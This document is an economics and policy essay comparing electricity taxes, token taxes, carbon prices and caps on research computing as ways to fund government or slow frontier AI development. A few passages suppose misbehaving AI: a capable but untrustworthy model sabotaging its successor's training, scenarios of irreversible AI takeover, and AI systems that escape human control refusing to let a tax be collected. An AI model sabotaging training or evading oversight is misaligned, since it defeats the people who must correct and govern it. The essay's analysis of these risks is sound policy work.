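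The choice of tax base matters for frontier AI because a gross receipts tax covers the computing that a developer rents for research as well as the computing it rents to answer customers. A 2% tax, passed on in full to developers, would have cost Anthropic up to $200 million in the third quarter of 2026. The staff assume that a cost of this size will not change anyone's plans. They have not proposed a separate tax on energy, which Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, wants to add.

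A token tax would come closer to taxing AI products alone. Ramzanali classifies it as a tax on AI companies and their products, not on data centers, and expects AI companies and their business customers to bear it. A tax of $1 per million tokens would add a fifth of a cent to an exchange of 2,000 tokens.

A flat tax per token would fall unevenly because tokens differ greatly in value. Suppose one model costs $25 per million tokens and a much smaller one costs 10 cents. A tax of $1 per million tokens would add 4% to the price of the larger model and make the smaller one eleven times as expensive. This would give customers a reason to choose the larger model, which is the opposite of what thezvi hopes a tax would do. A percentage tax on AI revenue avoids this problem and is probably a better way to raise money.

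### Paying for the grid

Many complaints about data centers are that they raise other people's electric bills, and a tax is poorly suited to fixing that. Virginia's tax revenue goes into the general budget, so it does not directly pay for power lines or lower anyone's rates. Utility regulators can address the problem by making data centers pay for the equipment they need.

Virginia's regulator, the State Corporation Commission, has ordered data centers and other large customers to pay for certain new transmission projects that their developments require, according to Fox 5 DC's *Virginia orders data centers to pay for new transmission infrastructure*. Utilities could previously spread those costs over households and small businesses. From January 2027, the largest customers will also have to pay for at least 85% of the transmission and distribution capacity in their contracts and 60% of the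 generating capacity, according to American Action Forum's *Virginia's New Data Center Electricity Rate Class*. An operator that reserves 100 megawatts and uses only 50 will still pay for 85 megawatts of transmission and distribution capacity. These minimum charges protect other customers if a data center turns out smaller than its owner promised.

In Congress, the Ratepayer Protection Act and the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which the Senate passed in November 2026, also deal with data centers' grid costs.

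These charges cost developers money, as taxes do, but a company that pays for its own transmission line gets the line in return, possibly sooner than if regulators had to persuade households to help pay for it. The minimum payments also do little to discourage computing once a data center exists. An operator already paying for 85 megawatts of wires saves nothing on them by using 50 megawatts instead of 80. The payments do give companies a good reason not to reserve capacity for projects that may never happen, so the rule could reduce speculative requests without reducing AI research.

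### Taxing carbon instead

If pollution is the main worry, a carbon price is a better tool than a flat electricity tax. It charges for each ton of carbon dioxide and leaves the operator to decide whether to save electricity, buy cleaner power or pay. Virginia's tax is the same whether the electricity comes from coal or on-site solar panels, and it doesn't change with the time of day or the strain on the grid. Donnellan and National Law Review both comment on the tax's equal treatment of power sources, at least one of them critically.

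Virginia's tax of $11 per megawatt-hour puts a lower price on carbon dioxide from coal than from gas, even though coal is the dirtier fuel. A modern gas plant releases about 0.4 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour and a coal plant about 1 ton, so the tax comes to about $27.50 a ton for gas power and $11 a ton for coal power. Solar power is also taxed at the full $11 per megawatt-hour, although it releases no carbon dioxide while it runs.

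Virginia is also rejoining the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a program that requires power companies to buy credits for the carbon they release. Cline and colleagues report that Dominion Energy, a Virginia utility, had to start buying credits in July 2026 and planned to recover the cost from its customers starting in March 2027. This carbon price also applies to electricity for homes and factories, which makes sense because a ton of carbon does the same damage whoever caused it. A carbon tax on data centers alone would be harder to defend on environmental grounds, but it might be easier to get through a legislature. It would also raise a lot of money at first because companies are planning huge gas plants for data centers.

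A weakness of using a carbon price to slow AI is that a developer with enough nuclear, wind or solar power could train a larger model and owe nothing. A shortage of clean power might delay some projects for a while, but supporters of a carbon price want that shortage to end.

### When the budget depends on the data centers

Economists have known since Frank Ramsey's work in 1927 that a government can raise money with the least disruption by taxing things people will keep buying anyway. A tax meant to slow AI development must instead fall on something people will buy less of when it is taxed. Suppose Virginia's data centers use 54.5 terawatt-hours of electricity in a year and pay $600 million in tax on it. If the state doubled the rate and operators halved their electricity use, the tax would cut computing drastically but still raise only $600 million.

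The conflict grows once a government has promised the money. Virginia has allocated the revenue from its tax on data center electricity to education and health care. Yancey (2026), in *Taxes from data center electricity helps lower health insurance rates*, links the tax to lower premiums for 200,000 Virginians and warns that it could give the state a reason to want more data centers. Bacon's Rebellion likewise predicts that the state will become attached to the revenue and find the tax hard to remove in 2028.

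For now the cap limits that stake. Once data centers use enough electricity to bring in $600 million, the state gets no more from this tax even if the industry doubles, so it needs existing data centers to keep running but doesn't need more of them. But legislators can raise the cap or extend the tax, and they have asked a joint subcommittee to recommend more ways to raise direct revenue from the industry by December 15, 2026. Spanberger said of the tax in June that "this is only the beginning", according to the Virginia Governor's Office. Loudoun County, in northern Virginia, shows how dependent a government can become on the industry, with data centers providing 40% of its tax revenue.

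This dependence is a bigger obstacle to slowing data centers than to slowing frontier research. By the earlier estimate, the five leading developers had only about one-eighteenth of the world's data-center capacity, and they used part of that to serve customers. A government could probably restrict research computing severely and still collect most of an electricity tax, at least at first. It would lose more later if fewer new models meant fewer customers and fewer new data centers. Warren would use the money for universal health care and guaranteed jobs, which need funding every year, so a federal government that relied on her tax would also have to consider that later loss.

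## The case against taxing computing

Most economic objections to a compute tax apply whether the government wants to slow AI or only to raise money. The main one is that businesses buy computing in order to produce something else, and economists generally advise governments to tax the finished product instead. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, compare a tax on computing to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". (Korinek has an unpaid advisory post at Anthropic, which had no input into the article.)

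### Taxing an input

Suppose a data center sells computing to a drug company, which sells medicine to patients. The company can make a batch with either $60 of computing and $30 of laboratory work or $20 of computing and $80 of laboratory work. Competition keeps the price of a batch equal to what it costs to make, including tax.

| Cost of a batch | Mostly computing | Mostly laboratory work |
|---|---|---|
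| No tax | $90 | $100 |
| 50% tax on computing | $120 | $110 |
| $20 tax on the finished batch | $110 | $120 |

Without a tax, the company relies on computing and patients pay $90. A 50% tax on computing makes it shift towards laboratory work, and patients then pay $110. The government collects only $10 of the $20 increase, because the other $10 covers the more expensive production method. If the government taxes the finished batch instead, patients still pay $110, but the company keeps the cheaper method and the government collects the full $20.

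This is one case of a general result that Diamond and Mirrlees proved in *Optimal Taxation and Public Production I* (1971). The best tax system normally has no taxes on intermediate goods, which firms sell to each other for use in production. A government that wants to redistribute income should do so by taxing what people buy and earn, and let businesses produce as cheaply as they can, a condition economists call production efficiency. According to *Optimal Inefficient Production*, the same theorem also supports policies such as free trade and equal taxation of different industries.

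The theorem requires firms to compete and the government to take any pure profits they earn. The government must also be able to tax every sale to consumers at whatever rate it likes, and production must not directly harm consumers. People who want to slow AI think this last condition does not hold. If each dollar of computing in the example did 50 cents of harm to outsiders, the second row of the table would show the full cost to society, and the laboratory method would be $10 cheaper. The tax on computing would then lead the company to choose the laboratory method, but the tax on medicine would not.

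The assumption of competition is doubtful too, since a few companies sell most AI chips and cloud computing. But if those companies charge well above their costs, customers already buy less computing than they should, and a tax would make them buy even less. Korinek and Lockwood would instead tax the sellers' excess profits, which wouldn't discourage useful investment.

Albrecht, an economist with a free-market outlook, adds that data centers are capital. He relies on 1980s work by Christophe Chamley and Kenneth Judd, who found that in the long run governments should not tax capital at all. If a tax makes data centers less profitable, investors build fewer of them, workers have less equipment, and wages fall. Chamley and Judd's result is more controversial than Albrecht's essay suggests. Korinek and Lockwood point out that Diamond himself, writing with Emmanuel Saez in 2011, recommended taxing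 capital income. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, observes that most countries tax capital anyway. He thinks such taxes may be worth the lost investment because they help people see the economic system as legitimate.

Albrecht also claims that a compute tax would compound through the supply chain, just as he says a 10% tariff on car parts becomes a 30% tax on the car. A tax charged only once wouldn't compound. If computing is a fifth of a product's cost, a 10% tax on computing raises the product's cost by 2%, and the final price also rises by 2% if every seller keeps the same percentage margin. The tax would compound only if the government taxed the same computing several times, for example when a cloud company imports the chips, when a developer rents them and when the developer sells the tokens.

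He is on firmer ground about high rates. The value lost when a tax discourages purchases is roughly

$$\text{loss}=\tfrac{1}{2}\,e\,t^{2}S,$$

where *S* is spending on computing before the tax, *t* is the tax rate and *e* is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. If *S* is $100 billion and *e* is 1, a 10% tax destroys about $500 million of value and a 40% tax destroys about $8 billion. A tax that only raises money can stay at the low end. A tax meant to slow AI may have to be high, so this objection is most serious for the tax that would actually work. The formula leaves out any harm to outsiders that the tax prevents, though.

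### Useful applications

Pascual Restrepo thinks a compute tax would slow weather forecasting and fraud detection as well as drug discovery, according to PYMNTS. The effect would depend on how much of their budget goes to computing. If a drug project spends 5% of its budget on computing, a 10% tax would raise its costs by 0.5%. A young forecasting company that spends 70% of its budget on rented chips would face a 7% increase, and might have no profits to absorb it.

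The obvious remedy is to exempt companies below a certain size. A threshold of $1 billion a year in research computing would easily catch Anthropic and almost certainly spare any forecasting start-up. But suppose the rate is 20%, and a company that crosses the threshold owes tax on all its research computing. A developer that spends $999 million owes nothing, while one that spends $1.001 billion owes about $200 million. The second developer would have a strong incentive to cut its spending slightly or move some of it to another company.

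Taxing only the spending above $1 billion removes most of this problem, because the second developer then owes $200,000. A company that spends $2 billion could still save $200 million by splitting in half, unless the law combines the spending of companies with the same owner.

Exemptions by purpose are harder to enforce. Faivre and Cen, who see a role for AI taxes, warn that firms will relabel their systems or change them just enough to fall outside a legal definition. They suggest relying on companies' own claims, so that a firm that advertises an AI product would owe tax on all its data-center activity. This would be easy to administer and would discourage companies from exaggerating how much AI they use. But a bank that advertises an AI assistant would also owe tax on the computing it uses for ordinary accounts.

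Albrecht expects people to seek exemptions for medical research, climate modeling and national security, and thinks each exemption would attract lobbyists. Faivre and Cen also worry about lobbying. AI companies have money and technical expertise, while the people an AI tax is meant to help are numerous and poorly organized, so Congress could pass a tax that the largest developers helped to write. Faivre and Cen cite evidence that companies that lobby more pay lower effective tax rates.

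Even a perfect exemption would protect only the computing that drug companies and forecasters do themselves. Many of them also use general models from frontier developers, so a tax that delays the next model would also delay their access to it.

### Taxing labor less

People who worry about jobs could instead support changing existing taxes. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, argues that the American tax code already favors machines, because a company with 1,000 workers pays more in total taxes than one that earns the same revenue with 1,000 machines. He would correct that before creating a tax on computing.

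An American employer pays $7,650 in payroll tax on a $100,000 salary, and the worker pays the same amount. A company that spends $100,000 on a machine pays no payroll tax. Korinek and Lockwood explain that a company that borrows to buy equipment can often deduct both the interest on the loan and the cost of the equipment before the equipment wears out. Together, the two deductions can push the effective tax rate below zero, which means the government subsidizes the purchase.

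The government could fix this by cutting payroll taxes, making companies spread out their deductions for equipment, or both. It could also charge a payroll tax on AI, but Faivre and Cen point out that it is hard to say what an AI system's "pay" would be.

Cutting payroll taxes and spreading out deductions would suit someone who wants employers to keep more workers, but would do much less for someone who wants to delay frontier models. A payroll tax cut would leave the price of research computing unchanged and make AI researchers slightly cheaper to employ. Spreading out the deductions would affect chips, but by the earlier calculation, losing the immediate deduction would cost a profitable cloud company only about 2.9% of the chips' price.

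### When Korinek and Lockwood would tax compute

In the first of two future stages that Korinek and Lockwood describe, AI does more and more of the work but people still consume most of what the economy produces. They argue that the government should then rely mainly on consumption taxes. A household would pay tax on its chatbot subscription, but a manufacturer or research laboratory would pay no tax on the AI it uses. They see a compute tax as a fallback in case the government can't tax consumption well enough, and they advise exempting AI development from it, which is what a supporter of slowing the frontier would want to tax.

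The second stage begins when autonomous AI systems produce most of the economy's output and use a growing share of it to expand. Taxing what people consume would then miss much of the economy, so Korinek and Lockwood would tax the systems' capital, including their computing. They compare this to harvesting, because whatever the government takes now can't grow. In their simplest model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4% a year. In a more general version with standard values and capital that earns 20% a year, the best tax rate is about 11%.

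By that time, the AI that some people want to delay would already exist. Weinzierl also doubts a tax would have much effect if humans were no longer in charge, since he sees no reason for the AI systems to let anyone collect it.

Korinek and Lockwood recognize an exception in the first stage. They cite work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz which found that a government may do better to abandon production efficiency and discourage technologies that replace workers when redistribution is costly. A tax on robots, for example, could lead companies to develop tools that make workers more productive instead. Korinek and Lockwood write that similar reasoning applies to taxes on compute and tokens, although it loses its force once labor is nearly worthless. Reason Foundation and Albrecht repeat the comparison with steel, but neither mentions this exception.

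*Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) reaches a different timetable, using a model with manual workers and cognitive workers, who do mental work. The government wants to redistribute income but can't force people to earn as much as they are able to. If it taxes cognitive workers too heavily, they can work fewer hours, earn only as much as manual workers and be taxed like them. AI that competes with cognitive workers lowers their hourly wage, so they would have to work longer to earn even that much, which makes this option less attractive. The best policy in the model is therefore to subsidize AI at first. Once cognitive work pays so badly that people consider switching to manual jobs, the reasoning reverses and the best policy is to tax AI.

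Growiec and colleagues think this point could come soon, but their model gives no date or tax rate. It also leaves out research and the risk of catastrophe, so a government can't use it to decide whether to delay the next frontier model.

### The cost of delay

Some opponents of the tax object to slowing AI by any means, because people would wait longer for its benefits. Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argues that "computing is not a vice" and that governments should not treat it like cigarettes. However, a corrective tax can be justified on any activity that harms other people, whether or not it is a vice.

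Reason Foundation also says that using less AI across the economy would do far more harm than good. Its examples are medical advances, translation and engineering, but it doesn't estimate how much a tax would slow them or how much harm that would do. It criticizes the tax's supporters for making overconfident predictions, but its own prediction seems overconfident too.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) is a think tank that generally favors faster innovation and lighter regulation of technology. Its *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* cites a Congressional Budget Office projection that American productivity will grow by 1.4% a year from 2025 to 2035, compared with the 3% or more that was common in the 1960s. Ten years of growth at 3% instead of 1.4% would make output per hour about 17% higher, but ITIF doesn't estimate how much of that gain AI would provide or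 how much a tax would prevent.

Most of ITIF's other figures are about whether the government needs the money. Labor now receives about 57% of national income, and ITIF calculates that this share would have to fall by five percentage points in a single year before tax revenue declined. Over the past 73 years it has fallen by only about 0.1% a year. ITIF also cites an estimate that at most 8% of jobs are at high risk of automation. These figures are reasonable grounds for doubting that the tax base is about to collapse, though the 73-year record comes almost entirely from before computers could do much office work. They are of little help in estimating what would be lost by delaying a frontier model.

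ITIF also expects a tax to drive AI development abroad without slowing it much worldwide. If so, new drugs would arrive at about the same time as they would without the tax, and Americans could buy many of them from foreign companies. The United States would lose business and influence, and its companies would pay more to use AI at home, but delay would do little harm to the world.

Albrecht doesn't estimate the cost of delay either, and his suggestion that computing benefits outsiders rests on theory. As manufacturers make more chips, they learn to make them more cheaply, and cheaper computing can lead other companies to unexpected inventions. He admits that Nvidia may keep most of the savings from cheaper production, and he is wary of anyone who justifies a policy by claiming benefits or harms to outsiders. He also concedes that a compute tax might make sense for someone who simply wants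 less AI.

The disagreement depends on how large a disaster the delay might prevent and how much it would lower the chance of that disaster. For a rough calculation, suppose AI would add half a percentage point to American growth each year, and a tax sets everything back by one year. In an economy of about $30 trillion, output would then be lower by about $150 billion a year, or $1.5 trillion over a decade. To be worthwhile, the delay would have to cut the chance of the $3 trillion disaster in the earlier example by 50 percentage points, which is hard to believe. For a $300 trillion catastrophe, a cut of half a percentage point would be enough.

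The calculation leaves out people who die while waiting for a treatment. If a drug would save 10,000 lives a year, delaying it by a year means 10,000 more deaths, which later growth cannot reverse. The best reply is that a large enough catastrophe would kill far more people, but this justifies delay only if delay makes that catastrophe less likely.

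## The case for limiting research computing instead of taxing energy

Some people think delaying frontier AI could be worthwhile but oppose a tax on data centers' electricity, because it would tax the storage of hospital records as heavily as the research that worries them. They would prefer that governments limit the computing developers use to build better models and leave everyone free to use existing ones. Most want governments to be ready to impose this limit but are unsure when, or whether, they should.

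The idea gained support in the summer of 2026, when employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the American government to help create the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had more than 1,300 signatures, according to Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank. If a slowdown becomes necessary, they want the government to specify which automated research is severely risky, then encourage companies to move people and computing from it to safety work and to spreading existing AI. Fist, Khan and colleagues argue in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that any intervention should target only development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, and should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. A general electricity tax would meet neither condition, because it would also raise the cost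 of less dangerous development and of using existing AI.

### Fixing the price or fixing the quantity

A government could limit research computing with a tax or a cap (a legal maximum). If it knew exactly what computing was worth to developers, the choice would hardly matter, because it could match any cap with a tax that led developers to use the same amount. The economist Martin Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), worked out which is better when the government doesn't know. A tax sets the extra cost of each unit, but the government can't be sure how much computing developers will then use. It can fix that quantity with a cap, but then it can't be sure what the limit will cost.

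Suppose research computing costs $2 per chip-hour, and the government expects developers to buy 10 billion chip-hours a year but wants them to buy only 8 billion. It believes they will spend $20 billion a year whatever the price, so a tax of 50 cents per chip-hour, which raises the price to $2.50, should reduce purchases to 8 billion. It could instead cap purchases at 8 billion. But demand may be higher or lower than the government expects.

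| Demand at any given price | Purchases with no policy | With a 50-cent tax | With a cap of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| As expected | 10 billion | 8 billion | 8 billion |
| Twice as high | 20 billion | 16 billion | 8 billion |
| Half as high | 5 billion | 4 billion | 5 billion |

If demand is twice as high, the tax still cuts purchases by a fifth, but developers buy twice the target. Holding them to 8 billion chip-hours would take a tax of $3, six times as high. The cap holds them to 8 billion, but it makes them give up chip-hours that cost $2 to supply and that they value at up to $5. If demand is half as high, the cap has no effect.

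Which mistake is worse depends on how the harm grows. If every chip-hour does 50 cents of expected harm, however many developers buy, then 16 billion is the right amount when demand doubles, and the cap loses about $7.7 billion of value. But if 12 billion chip-hours are enough to develop a model that nobody can control, the tax would let developers go past that point and the cap would not. Weitzman compares such cases to an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Offering airlines a price per flight would get the cheapest planes but might not get enough of them, so it is better to order the flights.

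His general result is

$$\Delta=\frac{\sigma^{2}}{2\,(C'')^{2}}\,(C''+B''),$$

where *Δ* is the advantage of a tax over a cap. For AI, the thing the government wants more of is restraint, or computing that developers leave unbought. *C″* is how fast the cost of each further unit of restraint rises. *B″* is negative, and its size is how fast the benefit of each further unit falls. *σ²* measures the government's uncertainty about the cost. A cap is therefore better when the harm from an extra unit of computing changes more steeply than the unit's value to developers.

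Nobody can estimate the chance of disaster to within a factor of ten, but the formula does not include uncertainty about the harm, so this alone is not a reason to prefer a cap. The uncertainty does favor a cap if the danger is greatest when developers most want computing, a case Weitzman covers in a footnote. This seems quite likely for AI. If a discovery let companies automate their own research, extra computing would become more valuable to them and more dangerous to everyone else. A fixed tax would then allow the most research when it is most dangerous.

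The usual arguments for taxing pollution are also weaker here. Taxes work well when there are many independent polluters, because a single price leads those who can cut back cheaply to do most of the cutting. There are only about five leading frontier developers, and the same discoveries would probably raise demand at all of them. For carbon dioxide, Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, reports that the research strongly favors a tax, because emissions over five or ten years add only a little to what is already in the atmosphere. But at a developer whose spending on computing grows fourfold every year, as Anthropic's roughly has, the latest year accounts for three quarters of everything it has ever spent, so one year's mistake matters much more than it does for carbon dioxide.

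A government doesn't have to choose only one. Weitzman notes that a price combined with limits on quantity can do better than either alone.

### A cap on each company's research

The proposal felipecalerof published in June 2026 is a combination of this kind. It would cap the computing each company may use for R&D in a year. It would tax computing below the cap progressively, starting at a level of use high enough to spare small companies. It would also separately limit the computing used in any single training run.

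He proposes the cap for dangers that might appear suddenly, such as a misaligned model, and the tax for harms that grow gradually as AI improves and that society needs time to adapt to. The limit on training runs would stop a company from using its whole research allowance on one enormous run. It would also take effect sooner than restrictions on experiments. Those slow the discovery of new methods over years, whereas a company can often get a better model quickly by applying existing methods at a larger scale.

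He leaves the numbers open, but an example shows how the cap and the tax would work together. Suppose the cap is equivalent to $10 billion of research computing a year, the tax starts at $5 billion, and the rate on each extra dollar rises steadily from zero there to 100% at the cap. A company that uses $1 billion of research computing owes nothing. One that uses $8 billion owes $900 million, and its next dollar of computing costs $1.60. One that reaches the cap owes $2.5 billion and cannot buy more. At its rate of spending in the first half of 2026, Anthropic would have been on course to exceed this cap.

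The government would count computing operations instead of dollars, including those used in failed experiments. It could also raise a company's cap after approving its safety case, a documented argument that the company can manage faster progress. Safety research would then let a company do more of its other research, which is a stronger incentive to work on safety than most developers have now.

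As methods improve, each unit of computing becomes more valuable to developers, so a fixed tax slows them less and less. felipecalerof sees some benefit in this because progress continues gradually, which limits the unused potential (the "overhang") that allows rapid catch-up when restraint ends. A government that wanted steady restraint would have to keep raising the rate.

He also prefers a long slowdown to a short pause. He thinks preparation is most useful shortly before a dangerous capability arrives, when researchers can study models that nearly have it and use them in safety work. Nobody knows exactly when that period will begin, and a six-month pause that comes too early could use up political support for restraint while researchers still have little to study.

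To address job losses, felipecalerof suggests instead taxing deployment at a rate that rises with a model's capability, assuming that more capable models are more likely to replace workers. A flat token tax would fall equally on AI that helps a nurse write notes and AI that replaces her. He is unsure about his assumption and would change the tax to fit the evidence. If job losses depended on the total amount of AI use instead, the tax should be flat, and if AI displaced hardly anyone, there should be no tax. Capability would be hard to measure well enough to set the rates. The rates also could not go very high, because businesses could switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers.

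A research cap is less certain to slow the discovery of new methods than the proposal suggests. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 innovations used in training the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates how much computing went into developing each. Among innovations that needed significant computing, the requirement doubled every year, but Barnett doubts that caps alone would slow innovation much. felipecalerof acknowledges that ideas spread through published papers and between companies. A cap on each company would also hold back only the leaders and let others catch up, which could leave more companies able to build a dangerous model.

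### Minimum shares, older models and risk limits

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed forecasts of advanced AI, published *How to pace the US frontier*, which offers four options. The most developed one would require companies to use a set share of their computing for things other than improving their models.

The simplest option is a temporary pause. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing to serve outside customers, which would leave none for training. The group treats this as a stopgap. Companies might prepare for it by generating training data in advance, and their engineers could keep finding ways to run existing models more cheaply.

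A longer-lasting rule would require companies to use, for example, at least 70% of their computing for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for building better models. Because regulators would struggle to tell safety research from other research, companies would have to publish its code and results, with limited exceptions. A company that used the safety share to improve its own models would then pay for all the work but share the benefits with its competitors. The publication requirement might also lead companies to keep their best methods out of safety experiments, which would make the experiments less useful. The group would therefore start with a safety share of about 5% and raise it once the publication rules worked.

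Shares of 70% and 25% would be a drastic change. At Anthropic, outside customers' share would have to double from its level in the first half of 2026. If most of the company's other computing in that period went into improving models, computing for this purpose would fall by around 90%.

The effect might not last, because a minimum share does not limit total computing. If Anthropic's computing kept growing fourfold a year, in less than two years 5% of it would equal all the computing Anthropic now uses for research. Growth might slow if Anthropic had fewer new models to sell. The AI Futures Project would have the government measure capabilities and adjust the shares. felipecalerof's cap avoids the problem because it limits the number of operations.

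The group also projected the effects of these shares with its own model of AI progress. It assumed that the rule would start once AI could do all of a company's software engineering, which its members' median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. It also assumed that the published safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of computing, effectively giving developers 10%. Most of the extra time in the projection comes at relatively low levels of capability. The group would prefer to gain it later, when AI is more dangerous and can help more with safety research. The projection's baseline uses the median assumptions of two of the group's forecasters, so it depends heavily on their views of how quickly AI would speed up AI research.

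An age limit would cause more of its delay at those higher levels. Companies could use a model to conduct or assist AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The rule would slow progress only slightly if AI contributes little to research, but considerably if each model greatly speeds up work on the next. It would also delay when a capable but untrustworthy model could sabotage its successor's training. The group would use this rule or the minimum shares, but not both. One reader of the AI Futures Project's post objected that it is hard to say when a model has finished training.

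Ideally, the group would limit risk directly. Independent assessors with an employee's access would estimate each company's chance of causing a catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum. As an example, the group supposes that AI developed at full speed would take 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. It supposes that regulation could reduce the chance of takeover to about 40%, or roughly 1% per company per month with three companies.

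The arithmetic is correct for 18 months, since three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month would together reach about 42%. But if the regulation extended the period to 30 months, the same monthly limit would allow a total risk of about 60%. To keep the total from rising, the government would have to set a lower monthly limit for a longer slowdown.

A risk limit, unlike a limit on computing, gives companies credit for using a safer but less efficient design. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi favors this option of the four, possibly with a minimum share for safety. The AI Futures Project admits that the risk estimates would be subjective, that companies would press assessors for favorable answers, and that a hostile government could use a bad assessment to punish a company it disliked.

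### Moratoriums on data centers

The bluntest limit on quantity is a ban on new data centers. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, that would halt construction until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. The ban would also cover upgrades and last until that law expressly ended it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. Unlike the sponsors of the federal data-center taxes, Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez openly want to slow AI development. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* calls the bill "a reasonable pause to the development of AI".

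The AI Data Center Moratorium Act has little chance of passing. The House version had nine Democratic co-sponsors when Ocasio-Cortez introduced it in June, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Most lawmakers in both parties have rejected a moratorium, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium*.

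A ban would probably affect other computing before frontier research, because developers could move chips from customers to research or outbid other tenants for space in existing buildings. It would eventually restrain developers too, because their computing could not keep growing fourfold a year without new buildings. By then it would have raised costs for banks, hospitals and start-ups. felipecalerof adds that people would lose the benefits of less capable AI, and institutions would lose the chance to get used to it before stronger systems arrived. Fist and Khan cite the bill as an example of the badly designed policy politicians might adopt under public pressure.

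Delay can still be a more powerful tool than an electricity tax. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calculates that even doubling electricity prices would cost an American data center less than a one-year delay would. Losing typical state tax incentives would cost it about 60% as much as the delay. These figures cover one facility's finances and don't measure how much later the next model would arrive.

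Texas tried something much narrower. On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott told regulators to stop connecting new data centers to the state's main grid until they had audited the projects' finances, ownership, and use of power and water. Large electricity users were asking for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand, and about 90% of the requests came from data centers, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). That is several times the capacity of all the world's data centers, so companies would never have built most of these projects even without the pause. Regulators also knew little about the projects. They had asked 377 data-center companies about water and power use, and only 28 had replied, Jacobs reports in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*.

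Abbott wanted to protect the grid and water supplies while keeping the investment. His order applied equally to AI and other computing, including cloud storage and cryptocurrency mining, but possibly not to sites that relied entirely on their own generators (National Law Review, 2026, *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections*). A frontier developer with its own gas turbines might therefore have kept building while a small cloud company waited for a grid connection. By mid-August the state planned to audit up to 300 projects (Cobler, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*). Policy watchers doubted that the audits would slow growth much (Cobler, 2026, *Data center audit lacks specifics*).

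### Telling research from service

A cap on research computing targets the right activity, but someone has to decide which computing counts as research. A chip running a finished model does much the same work whether answering a customer or writing synthetic text to train the next model. felipecalerof would count computing as R&D whenever the company controls it and the results help its R&D, including services it buys from others. The AI Futures Project would forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or to train on data from their customers, to stop them from having outsiders do their research.

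Companies would also have reasons to cheat. A developer might record research computing as computing used for customers, or divide itself into several companies, each with its own cap. felipecalerof says the law would have to count related companies' computing together. He suggests estimating research by subtracting the computing used for customers from the company's total, but this fails if the company exaggerates the customers' share. He wants a separate limit on very large training runs partly because they are harder to disguise.

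A progressive tax would need better records than a cap, because every misclassified experiment could change a company's bill. Weitzman points out that limits on quantity have a practical advantage when it is easy to check whether a company has met a standard but hard to measure everything it does. A company whose total computing was below the research cap would obviously comply, so nobody would need to sort its work into categories.

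Measurements from outside the chip might eventually help. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the power drawn by a single Nvidia H200, an AI accelerator, in 930 five-second samples. They could then tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in their training data. But they tested only one chip, and a frontier developer uses a great many at once. Even a perfect version of this method would not show whether inference served customers or research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers many such methods speculative and too easy for a determined operator to fool. Fist and colleagues write that no technology for verifying how companies use their computing is mature yet, and that barely 50 people in the world may be working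 on it.

For now, a limit on research would depend on auditors inside the companies. The AI Futures Project wants them to have the access of a privileged employee, backed by whistleblower protections and harsh penalties. METR, which evaluates AI models and their risks, has had employee-level access at Anthropic. But a reader of the group's post pointed out that this access is voluntary, so a company could withdraw it as soon as an audit threatened to restrict its training. Another reader compared the auditors with bank examiners, who have a legal right to enter.

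Giving AI auditors the same right would probably require an act of Congress. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could start slowing development today with little preparation, but one of its readers argued that no existing law clearly allows this and that an enforceable rule would take four to six years. Another replied that Congress has passed emergency laws in days. If the four-to-six-year estimate is roughly right, Congress would have to start work on a research limit years before anyone could be sure that a slowdown was necessary. An energy tax would probably be quicker to introduce.

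## How much a levy on electricity and water adds to the cost of computing

Developers pay far more for chips than for power, which limits how much an energy tax can add to the cost of computing. If electricity makes up a share *s* of the cost of computing, and a levy raises the price of electricity by a fraction *t*, then

$$\text{rise in the cost of computing}=s\times t.$$

If electricity is 7% of the cost of computing, for example, a levy that raises the price of electricity by half makes computing 3.5% more expensive. The increase is smaller if operators use electricity more efficiently or absorb some of the levy.

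### What a gigawatt of computing costs

Epoch AI estimates that a typical American data center with 1 gigawatt of computing equipment, all Nvidia GB200 servers, costs $8.5 billion a year, including financing. In its model, the equipment runs at 71% of its maximum power on average, and cooling and other overheads add 14% to that, so the whole site draws about 810 megawatts. Electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, an average of industrial prices that gives more weight to states with more data-center projects.

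A site about a quarter larger would draw one gigawatt on average and use 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If everything else grew in proportion, it would cost about $10.5 billion a year, of which $731 million, or 7%, would be for electricity.

| Part of the yearly cost | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computers and networking | about $7.9 billion | about 75% |
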